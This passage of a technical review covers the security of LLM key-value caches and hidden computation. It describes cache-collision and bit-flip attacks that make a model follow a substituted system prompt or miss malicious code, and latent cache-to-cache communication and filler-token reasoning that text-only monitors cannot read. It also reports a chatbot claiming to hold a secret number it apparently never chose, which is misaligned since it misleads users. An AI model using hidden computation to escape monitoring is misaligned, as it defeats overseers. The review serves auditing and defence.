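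OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, but the consequences could be serious for an application that relied on the model's answer. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, deliberately produced matches on a test server. In one test, the model followed a different system prompt from the one in the request. In another, an automated code reviewer failed to report a malicious package because the server had loaded the cache of harmless code. A log of the request would have contained the malicious code, even though the model never processed it.

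vLLM fixed the problem in version 0.7.2 by allowing an unpredictable starting value for the hashes, and later added the option of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* recommends a function of this kind as the best mitigation. Finding any two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take about $2^{128}$ computations. The stronger function adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most a millisecond for a 5,000-token prompt. Wu, Ying and colleagues found weak hash functions in four other serving programs too, and one of these, AIBrix, had adopted random starting values by the time they published.

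Strong hashing also depends on what goes into the hash. vLLM used to hash an image's pixel data without its dimensions, so two pictures that looked different could share an entry. It now hashes the dimensions too.

### Altered caches

Even if the lookup is correct, the stored numbers may have changed. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied single-bit flips in a cached system prompt. vLLM keeps one copy of each cached prompt block in graphics memory for all the requests that use it, and does not check whether it has changed. In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number almost always left the replies coherent but often changed them. The damage affected only requests that shared the cached prefix and did not fade over the next 100 requests.

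A changed reply can still be correct, so *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), by the same researchers, measures the harm. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly before the flip.

| Task | Replies that changed | Replies that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
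| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Harm was almost entirely limited to questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway when asked repeatedly. Most wrong answers therefore looked like ordinary mistakes, and an operator who monitored only the replies would have trouble noticing a fault. For example, GCVE (2026) lists a disputed claim that vLLM versions up to 0.19.0 could use cache memory without initializing it first, but according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141*, the differing outputs might result from the way the server groups requests.

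Yamamoto and Matsuura instead recommend storing each block with a checksum, a short number computed from the block's contents, and verifying it before each use. This detected all 120 flips in their test with negligible overhead.

They introduced every flip in software. Other researchers have shown that one program can flip bits in another's memory on some graphics cards, but nobody has demonstrated the complete attack on a long-lived shared block. vLLM's maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Error-correcting memory would catch most flips, although some cloud providers leave it off by default. Checksums would be useful even without an attacker, because bits can also be corrupted by accident. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, describe silent data corruption as an unavoidable part of running very large clusters.

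An ordinary checksum does not stop an intruder who can write to the storage, because the intruder can replace the checksum along with the data. VeilKV adds an authentication tag, which nobody can compute without a secret key. It also ties each private entry to its owner, request and key version, so an intruder cannot substitute one customer's valid entry for another's. It rejected all 493,640 altered or mislabelled entries in its tests. The prototype only simulated the hardware that would protect the keys, and assumed that nobody could restore an older copy of its records.

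### Moving caches to disk or across a network

While a cache stays in graphics memory, its secrecy depends mainly on the serving software and the machine's administrators. Moving it adds other parties that must be trusted. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record to a service that processes prompts on one machine and generates replies on another. The cache crosses the network before the first reply is complete. When the conversation pauses, the service moves the cache to a remote disk, then reloads it when the doctor returns an hour later. The hospital now relies on the network and the storage system to keep the record secret, and the service relies on them to return the cache unchanged.

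The problem can also affect confidential computing, in which the processor seals off an area of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. Luo and colleagues observe that fast serving designs place the cache outside this area because of the cache's size. If the cache is not encrypted when it leaves, the cloud company operating the machine can read data that the sealed area was meant to hide.

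Encryption at rest, which means encrypting data in storage, covers only some of these risks.

| Threat | Does encryption at rest help? |
|---|---|
| Someone obtains a stolen or discarded disk | Yes, if the keys are elsewhere |
| An intruder reads the cache through software that can decrypt it | No |
| Someone reads memory while the model is using the cache | No |
| Someone intercepts the cache between machines | Only if it stays encrypted during the transfer |
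| The provider, which holds the keys, reads the cache | No |
| Someone alters a stored entry | Only if the system also authenticates the data |
| Another customer times replies | No |

Computing attention normally requires the decrypted numbers, so some part of the system must have access to them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Luo and colleagues consider it far too slow for this purpose. Zhou and colleagues found that every cryptographic or hardware defence against the provider in their review required the provider's cooperation, so customers cannot add such protections themselves.

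## Information in the cache that the visible text does not show

Someone who has the model's weights and every token the model processed can throw the key-value cache away and compute it again. This limits what the cache of a standard transformer can hide. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that randomness does not get around this limit. The serving program usually picks each new token partly at random, but this randomness can reach the cache only through the token it picks. If $C$ is the cache, $x_{1:n}$ the full sequence of tokens and $\theta$ the weights, then

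$$C=f(x_{1:n},\theta)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad H(C\mid x_{1:n},\theta)=0$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the cache that remains for someone who knows the tokens and the weights.

The cache might contain a number that the model has not written down. For example, whenever a model processes a certain request, the vectors at that point might represent 7 as the selected number. Kocakir and Ugurdag's conclusion that an unwritten "decision" on a number leaves no trace in the hardware is therefore slightly too strong. However, anyone who ran the same tokens through the same model would get the same number, so the cache cannot hold a choice that could have gone differently with exactly the same text.

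### Rounding differences

Anthropic's promise that caching does not change a response fits the recomputation argument. Gu and colleagues found small differences between cached and fresh embeddings, but arithmetic probably explains them. Some responses, especially unusually slow ones, contained a third version of the embedding. Gu and colleagues suggest that a different type of graphics processor computed it. If so, caching is only one of several ordinary causes of such differences.

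*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared text generation with and without a cache on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Each model answered 700 school mathematics problems with five random seeds and three ways of choosing tokens, which gave 31,500 pairs of runs on the same processor. At 16-bit precision, the two texts differed in every pair. With a cache, the processor adds the numbers in a different order and so rounds them differently. At 32-bit precision, in a smaller test with 600 problems per model, no token changed.

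The result at 32 bits points to rounding as the cause, but the size of the effect at 16 bits is much less certain. Chodavarapu and Xu measured how far apart the two runs' predictions for the next token were, using KL divergence, a standard measure. The average was about 11 in the main experiment and 0.11 in the smaller one. Part of this hundredfold difference may arise because two runs that have already written different words are predicting how different texts continue.

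Processing the prompt gave identical internal states with and without the cache. The differences began during generation, where a tiny rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is selected. An investigator who wants to reconstruct an old cache should therefore feed the recorded tokens to the model instead of regenerating the reply. Matching the old cache exactly, including its rounding, would also require the same hardware, software and order of computation.

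### Hidden instructions and reasoning

Most records don't show everything in the cache because they leave out tokens. OpenAI leaves its hidden system message out of the cached-token counts that customers see. The message can change without the customer editing any text. For example, on GPT-6 models, changing the reasoning effort setting can rewrite the hidden instructions. Anthropic also writes its reasoning and effort settings into the prompt. A full token log would show all of this, but only the provider has one.

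A model's private reasoning is usually longer than these instructions and more relevant to its reply. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains how the company handles it. Claude may write out its reasoning before answering, and the API then returns a "thinking block". Customers never see the original wording. The block contains either a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field. It also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the customer sends the conversation back with the next message, the server can decrypt this copy and put the original reasoning into the prompt.

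A customer can hold a complete record of the reasoning without being able to read it. The same is true of the short progress notes that some Claude models write between tool calls. The customer can read only a summary of each note, but the model gets the full version back.

Suppose a user asks Claude to host a game of Hangman. Claude writes in its reasoning that the word is "jazz", but its reply says only that it has chosen a word. The user then guesses the letter A. On older models, the API removes the reasoning at this point and processes the conversation without it. The API keeps the reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models, so "jazz" is still in the prompt and its keys and values can be in the cache. The visible conversation is the same in both cases.

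Fully removing a thinking block requires discarding both its own keys and values and those of the text after it. The model wrote "I've chosen a word" after the reasoning, so the keys and values for that sentence also carry information from it. If a service kept them, part of the reasoning could influence later replies even though the word "jazz" was no longer in the prompt. Anthropic's rules avoid this. Anthropic says that when the API drops a block, the cached prefix changes from that block's position onward, so the old entries for the reply no longer match. The server has to process the visible reply again without the reasoning.

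On its newest models, Anthropic also restricts when the model can use old reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, a block of reasoning depends on everything before it. If the customer has changed an earlier message, the instructions or the tools, the API may reject the request, or drop the affected blocks if the customer has chosen that option. It also drops blocks that the current model cannot read and some from other accounts. It does not return an error in these two cases, but the response can list the dropped blocks.

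To find out what each reply in a conversation was based on, an auditor has to know which blocks the API dropped from each request. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. If a customer starts with Fable and switches to Opus for one reply, Opus answers without Fable's earlier reasoning, and Fable gets it back when the customer returns. The stored conversation contains the reasoning throughout, so it doesn't show that Opus answered without it.

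Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* gives the reason for the rule about changes earlier in the conversation. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, and competitors could use the output to train their own models. The rule applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

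The article also says that thinking blocks can contain private information, which "isn't visible when you inspect a transcript". This protects people if a transcript leaks, but it prevents reviewers outside Anthropic from checking the reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide tells customers who remove a password or personal data from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where the information first appeared, because those blocks might still contain a copy that the customer could not find.

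### Caches that differ from their text

Recomputing the cache works only if the service produced it by running the model on the recorded tokens and did not change it afterwards. Operators may compress the cache by storing each number with fewer bits, or prune it by discarding the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. With the full token log, an investigator can rebuild the cache as it was before compression, but reproducing the compressed version also requires the compression settings.

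Pruning the cache can also leave traces of discarded text. If a service discards the entries for a patient's name but keeps those for the following paragraph, the remaining entries may still carry information about the name, because the model could attend to the name when it computed them. The name would appear in a log of the whole original text but not in a log of only the tokens still in the cache.

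If someone edits the cache, or a hardware fault changes it, rebuilding it from the log produces the cache as it should have been, without the change. An investigator who still has the altered cache could compare it with the rebuilt one and look for differences too large to be rounding errors. Once the server deletes the altered cache, the log contains no sign of the change.

A trained cache has no original text to rebuild it from. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced the cache of a long document with a much smaller, trained one. They had a model generate conversations about the document, then adjusted the numbers in the small cache until the model answered much as it would with the whole document in its prompt. On long-document tests, the small cache matched the performance of the full one with 38.6 times less memory.

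The keys and values in a trained cache do not correspond to particular tokens. A log of a user's conversation would contain the questions and answers but not the cache that shaped the answers. The source document would not be enough to reconstruct the cache, which also depends on the generated conversations and the details of training. For an audit, the operator would have to keep the cache itself, as it keeps the model's weights. A monitor that reads only text could not check whether the cache represented the document faithfully.

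Other research systems pass internal state between models instead of written messages. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues trained a small network that converts one model's cache and merges it with another's. The receiving model was about 3% to 5% more accurate than when the first model sent it text, and the exchange was at least twice as fast. Both original caches are still computed from tokens, so an investigator with both token logs, both models and the connecting network could reproduce the merged cache, but there would be no written message between the models to read.

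In *LatentMAS* (2025), by Zou, Yang and colleagues, several instances of a model work on a problem in turn. Each feeds its own output vectors back in as input without first turning them into words, then passes its cache to the next. Only the last one writes an answer, so the token log does not record the intermediate work. On nine benchmarks, the method was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives the researchers tested, with at least 70% fewer output tokens. An investigator who knew the exact procedure could reproduce the vectors, because it involves no random choice of words between the prompt and the final answer, but would still have to interpret them.

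| State | What a full token log recovers | What else an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache, with hidden instructions and reasoning | The whole cache, up to rounding | The weights |
| Compressed or pruned cache | The cache before compression | The compression settings |
| Edited or corrupted cache | The cache before the change | The altered cache itself |
| Trained cache (Cartridges) | The conversation around it | The trained cache itself |
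| Merged cache (Cache-to-Cache) | Each model's own cache, if the log covers both | The connecting network |
| Exchanged vectors (LatentMAS) | The prompts and the final answer | The exact procedure, to run it again |

### Plans for later words

Even an ordinary cache with a complete log may represent something that the text does not yet show. The clearest published example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers decomposed the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme,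 "habit".

They then changed these features to test their effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model was therefore using the planned word to choose the words before it. Later positions can get information from the line break only through its keys and values, so while the model wrote the line, the cache held a planned word that had not yet appeared in the text.

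The tokens still determine the plan, so someone who ran the first line through Claude 3.5 Haiku again would find the same features. A person who only read the line could guess at a rhyme but could not tell which one the model had planned.

It is less clear how often models do this in ordinary prose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's state at one position contains information about later words. The model may do extra work that is useful only later (pre-caching), or the work it does to predict the next word may also happen to be useful later (breadcrumbs).

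To separate these, they compared normal training with "myopic" training, in which each position learned only from its own prediction. In normal training, an error at a late position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, so the model can learn to prepare for later words. If normally trained models did much better than myopic ones, pre-caching would be the likely reason.

The models showed clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. On ordinary text, a small model lost little from myopic training, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but the loss grew with model size. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the trend with size is more relevant to current systems than the small model's result. Rhyme is also a special case, because a poet who does not plan the end of a line will often get stuck.

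### Secret numbers and words

Several groups have tested for unwritten information by asking a model to choose something, keep it secret and answer questions about it. If the model never writes the choice down, it can stay consistent only by using its internal state or by working out which answers still fit the conversation.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate trials they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. A player who has really chosen one number and answers honestly must satisfy

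$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes, when asked about } i)=1$$

For 11 of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, because they almost always answered no. Llama 3.1 8B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with sums of 0.98 and 1.085. But GPT-4o's sum came mainly from the number 7, to which it said yes 60.5% of the time. A player with a number in mind would score 1 for every range, while GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Even a sum of 1 would be weak evidence that a model had stored a number, since a model that always said yes to 7 and no to everything else would get the same score without storing anything.

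In a second test, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average. It answered all 250 without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, which GPT-4o mini never did. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable internal choice. However, when they told GPT-4o the object before every question and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. This suggests that the lack of a stable choice is at most part of the reason, and that most of the failures may come from mistakes in comparing objects.

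The third test was a number trick. The model had to imagine four numbers, shuffle and remove them according to instructions, and end with a number equal to one it had set aside earlier. Among the models that answered directly, the best succeeded in 26% of trials and most in under 6%. Models that could write out their reasoning before answering did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial, o3-mini in 97% and o4-mini in 36%. All of these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores do not describe current systems, though the benefit of writing the numbers down is more likely to have lasted.

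*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) measured that benefit directly. A model either hosted Hangman or played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the secret in one branch, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular word or illness, using five candidates that all fitted the conversation. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed, rejected the other candidates, and had not given the secret away earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, first with its reasoning deleted after every turn and then with all of it kept.

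| Model | Hangman, deleted | Hangman, kept | Diagnosis, deleted | Diagnosis, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

Keeping the reasoning made a large difference in Hangman. The exception in the diagnosis game, Qwen3 32B, often revealed its illness in the conversation. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from past conversations, helped little because the secret had never appeared in the conversation. A private note that the model updated each turn worked well and was usually shorter than 100 tokens. With it, Qwen3 235B passed all 50 Hangman games. In the successful cases, the secret was therefore in ordinary text that was hidden from the player but would appear in a complete token log.

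Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model working only from the public conversation can guarantee both that its secret stays fixed and that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses J. The correct answer is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz", but the model has the same conversation to work from in either case, so it cannot answer correctly for both.

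The proof assumes that the secret varies between games with the same opening. If a model always chose "jazz" after a given opening, it could answer every guess correctly from the public text, and a player who did not know this would still have many words to consider. The proof therefore rules out a fresh, unrecorded choice, as the recomputation argument does, but not a secret that the model derives from the text each time.

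Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT Voice in November 2026 by playing five games of Bulls and Cows with it. The host chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and after each guess says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to check after every answer which ones still fit.

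In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In the fourth game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, but when the experimenters guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one in four games, and each number contradicted at least four of its answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten.

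Five games on one account are a small sample, and OpenAI does not document whether the voice product keeps any reasoning between turns. Still, the result shows that the problem had not disappeared from a widely used service. The problem also harmed users, who spent the whole game guessing at a number that probably never existed.

Success in such a game would not prove that a number existed either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never chooses a number but keeps each answer consistent with at least one remaining possibility. Against the same guessing program, its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. A dishonest host that always gave the answer leaving the most possibilities open raised the average to 8.37 without contradicting itself. To rule this out, they propose that ordinary software choose the number, score the guesses and publish a hash of the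 number (with a random value added) before the game, so that the player can check it at the end. The number is then stored in a database record that the operator can read.

These failures are consistent with the evidence of planning in verse. For a rhyme, the model works out a likely word from the previous line and uses it within a few words. In the games, it has to make an arbitrary choice and use it correctly over many turns, which its training may have rarely rewarded. The tests also measure only answers. A model could represent a number internally but not use it to answer the next question, and detecting this would require examining its internal state.

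### Whether a reply was intended

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model consults its earlier internal state when asked about it. In one experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, such as "bread" in answer to a sentence about a crooked painting, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident.

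Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same text, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at positions before the reply, as if the model had already been thinking of bread. The model now accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word suited the conversation.

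The experiment does not show that the model remembered an intention, because a simpler mechanism that checks whether a word matches something already active at earlier positions would give the same result. Lindsey describes the introspective abilities he found as highly unreliable and dependent on context. He also had to insert the pattern artificially, so the altered conversation is a case of edited state. Rebuilding the cache from the text would remove the inserted "bread", and the model would probably call the word an accident again.

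## Experiments on reasoning over meaningless tokens

Besides planning a rhyme before writing it, a model might do a whole calculation without writing it down. To test for this, researchers forbid written reasoning and insert filler tokens between the question and the answer. The filler, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the problem. But the keys and values that the model computes at the filler positions can depend on the question. If accuracy rises, the model may have used the extra positions to work on the problem.

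### No gain in early models

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether models answer better after writing out their reasoning simply because the extra text gives them more room to compute. If so, the written steps might not show how a model reached its answer. On eight multiple-choice tests, the researchers replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had produced for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some.

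However, these tests had little room to show a benefit. Real written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra problems, but on the other seven tests it added less than five points or made the answers worse.

*LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) also found no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others.

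### Teaching small models to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that the design of transformers does not rule out such a gain. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of items, each made up of several digits, and the model must say whether any three different items add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum:

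$$\exists\, i,j,k\ \text{distinct}:\quad x_i+x_j+x_k\equiv \mathbf{0}\pmod{10}$$

For example, take A = (0,5), B = (7,5), C = (2,2) and D = (1,3). B, C and D add up to (10,10), which counts as (0,0), so the answer is yes. The model can use one dot for each pair of items. At the dot for B and C, one layer computes their sum, (9,7), and the next layer checks whether adding another item gives (0,0), which D does. Each pair can be checked without the results for the others, so the model can process all the dots at the same time.

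The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed on the longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when the training data also included written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, did not have this effect. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, because ordinary text contains few parallel solutions like the lists of pair sums.

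### Gains in frontier models

Larger models did not need this special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The models had to answer immediately. The filler was counting to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for the arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of problems they got right without and with filler.

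| Model | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 → 16.9 | 10.5 → 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 → 18.4 | 15.0 → 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 → 30.4 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 → 29.1 | 25.0 → 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 → 35.5 | 28.3 → 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 → 51.0 | 46.8 → 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 → 46.1 | 43.2 → 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 → 53.3 | 53.2 → 31.8 |

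The gains for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 gained nothing here, so Sachan's mixed result for that model may not generalize. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell with filler, which is odd because repeating the problem ten times instead raised it to 68%.

Repeating the problem generally worked at least as well as filler, especially for weaker models. The kind of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, which scored 50% on the competition problems with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. Very long filler often reduced the benefit.

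A reader suggested that the prompt might simply make the model try harder, since it announced filler tokens "to give you extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this by making the same announcement without supplying any filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost exactly its normal result. It scored 50.4% with filler but no announcement, so the filler itself was responsible for the gain.

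Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did. The model solved 90.6% of them when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt says his results are consistent with filler helping only with that part.

His next study, on two-hop questions, suggests a wider effect. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Earlier evidence that models can do this without writing out the steps was mixed, partly because a model may have memorized the final answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts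 without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and they already knew the other.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used real facts in combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorized. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

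The Gemini figures are less certain than the Claude ones. Google does not let customers switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the start of the model's reply, and he counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned anyway and that OpenRouter, the service he used to access it, did not pass the reasoning on.

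Models did better when they only had to add up several recalled numbers than when each fact depended on the previous one. This fits the way filler works, because a model can recall separate facts in parallel at different positions, but since the filler is fixed in advance, it doesn't let the model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

Some smaller models may benefit too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains on general-knowledge and science questions for several open models, but the best type and amount of filler differed by model. More than 64 padding tokens severely reduced the accuracy of every model except Llama 3.1 8B. This is weaker evidence than Greenblatt's comparison, which used one filler length per dataset for all models, because the best of many combinations can look helpful by chance.

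### Four tasks with known intermediate steps

Accuracy alone does not show what a model does at the filler positions, so Brauer and colleagues used open models, whose internal numbers they could read, and questions with an intermediate value they knew in advance. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, though each uses only a small part of them for any one token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without filler.

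| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a recalled name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | See below | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

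In the system of equations, the prompt might define `bec` as 50 and `cad` as 2 × `bec` − 21, then ask for 2 × `cad` − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 received an easier version because it did so badly on the original that there was little to measure.

The doubling on this task contrasts with Greenblatt's results for DeepSeek V3, which barely gained on ordinary arithmetic. The benefit evidently depends on the task as well as the model. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved from 43% to 47% on the letter questions but did not improve on addition. On sums of two facts, filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers, but the net gain was only three points, so it must also have made some correct answers wrong.

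Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help.

A model can also produce the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, some examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It produced the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots, and to 46% when it counted to 25.

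### Reading values with the logit lens

To see what the model represented at the dots, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$p_{\ell,i}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,N(h_{\ell,i})\right)$$

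Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $N$ is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores rank the tokens by how closely the vector resembles them. If "35" ranks first at a dot after the question about Mozart, the model is probably representing his age at death there.

When the model added two facts correctly, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had remembered both facts but failed to add them, which the dots and the wrong answer don't show. On DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the sum was among the two highest-ranked numbers in 22% of the correct cases and 2% of the wrong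 ones.

Filler also changed where the answer position got its information. In one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, 16% of the answer position's attention went directly to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and up to 18% went to the dots, which had attended to the question.

The hidden work looked different from written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the equations, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared across many positions, in the same order from earlier to later layers as they did without any filler. Brauer and colleagues describe this as the model's ordinary single-pass calculation, spread out, and caution that the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

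### Transplanting part of the cache

A value can be readable at a position without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used what it stored at the dots by moving parts of the KV cache from one prompt to another.

One prompt might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). Both continue with the same row of dots. The researchers run the model on both prompts, then replace the Mozart prompt's keys and values at the dots with those from the silicon prompt, called the donor, leaving the Mozart question in place. If the model gets nothing useful from the dots, this should not make 107 any more likely.

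The donor's answer became much more likely, rising from 96th to 11th place among DeepSeek V3's candidates for the next token over 500 pairs of prompts with 100 dots each. But the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when the donor prompt had originally produced a right answer and the other prompt a wrong one. The information at the dots influenced the answer but usually did not determine it, and the model could still read the original question directly.

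The result was similar for the equations, where the model had to calculate values instead of recalling them. The donor's answer moved from 236th place to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but changed it to the donor's answer in only 6%. Most of the changes damaged the calculation without replacing its result with the donor's.

A third test used the logit lens to choose which positions to transplant. For sums of two facts with 50 dots, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the lens most often showed the first number. The donor's answer rose 65 places, compared with 70 when they transplanted all the filler positions and 12 when they transplanted the other 41. The positions chosen with the lens therefore accounted for most of the effect. All the transplants were on DeepSeek V3.

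### Decoding without knowing the answer

In these tests the researchers knew which value to look for. An auditor would not, so Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that starts from the internal numbers alone:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score across many questions, which removes tokens that come from the prompt's format and not from the problem.
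3. Add up the scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-ranked tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The table shows how often the correct intermediate value was among the two highest-ranked tokens, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two.

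| Task and model | Top two tokens, no judge | Judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

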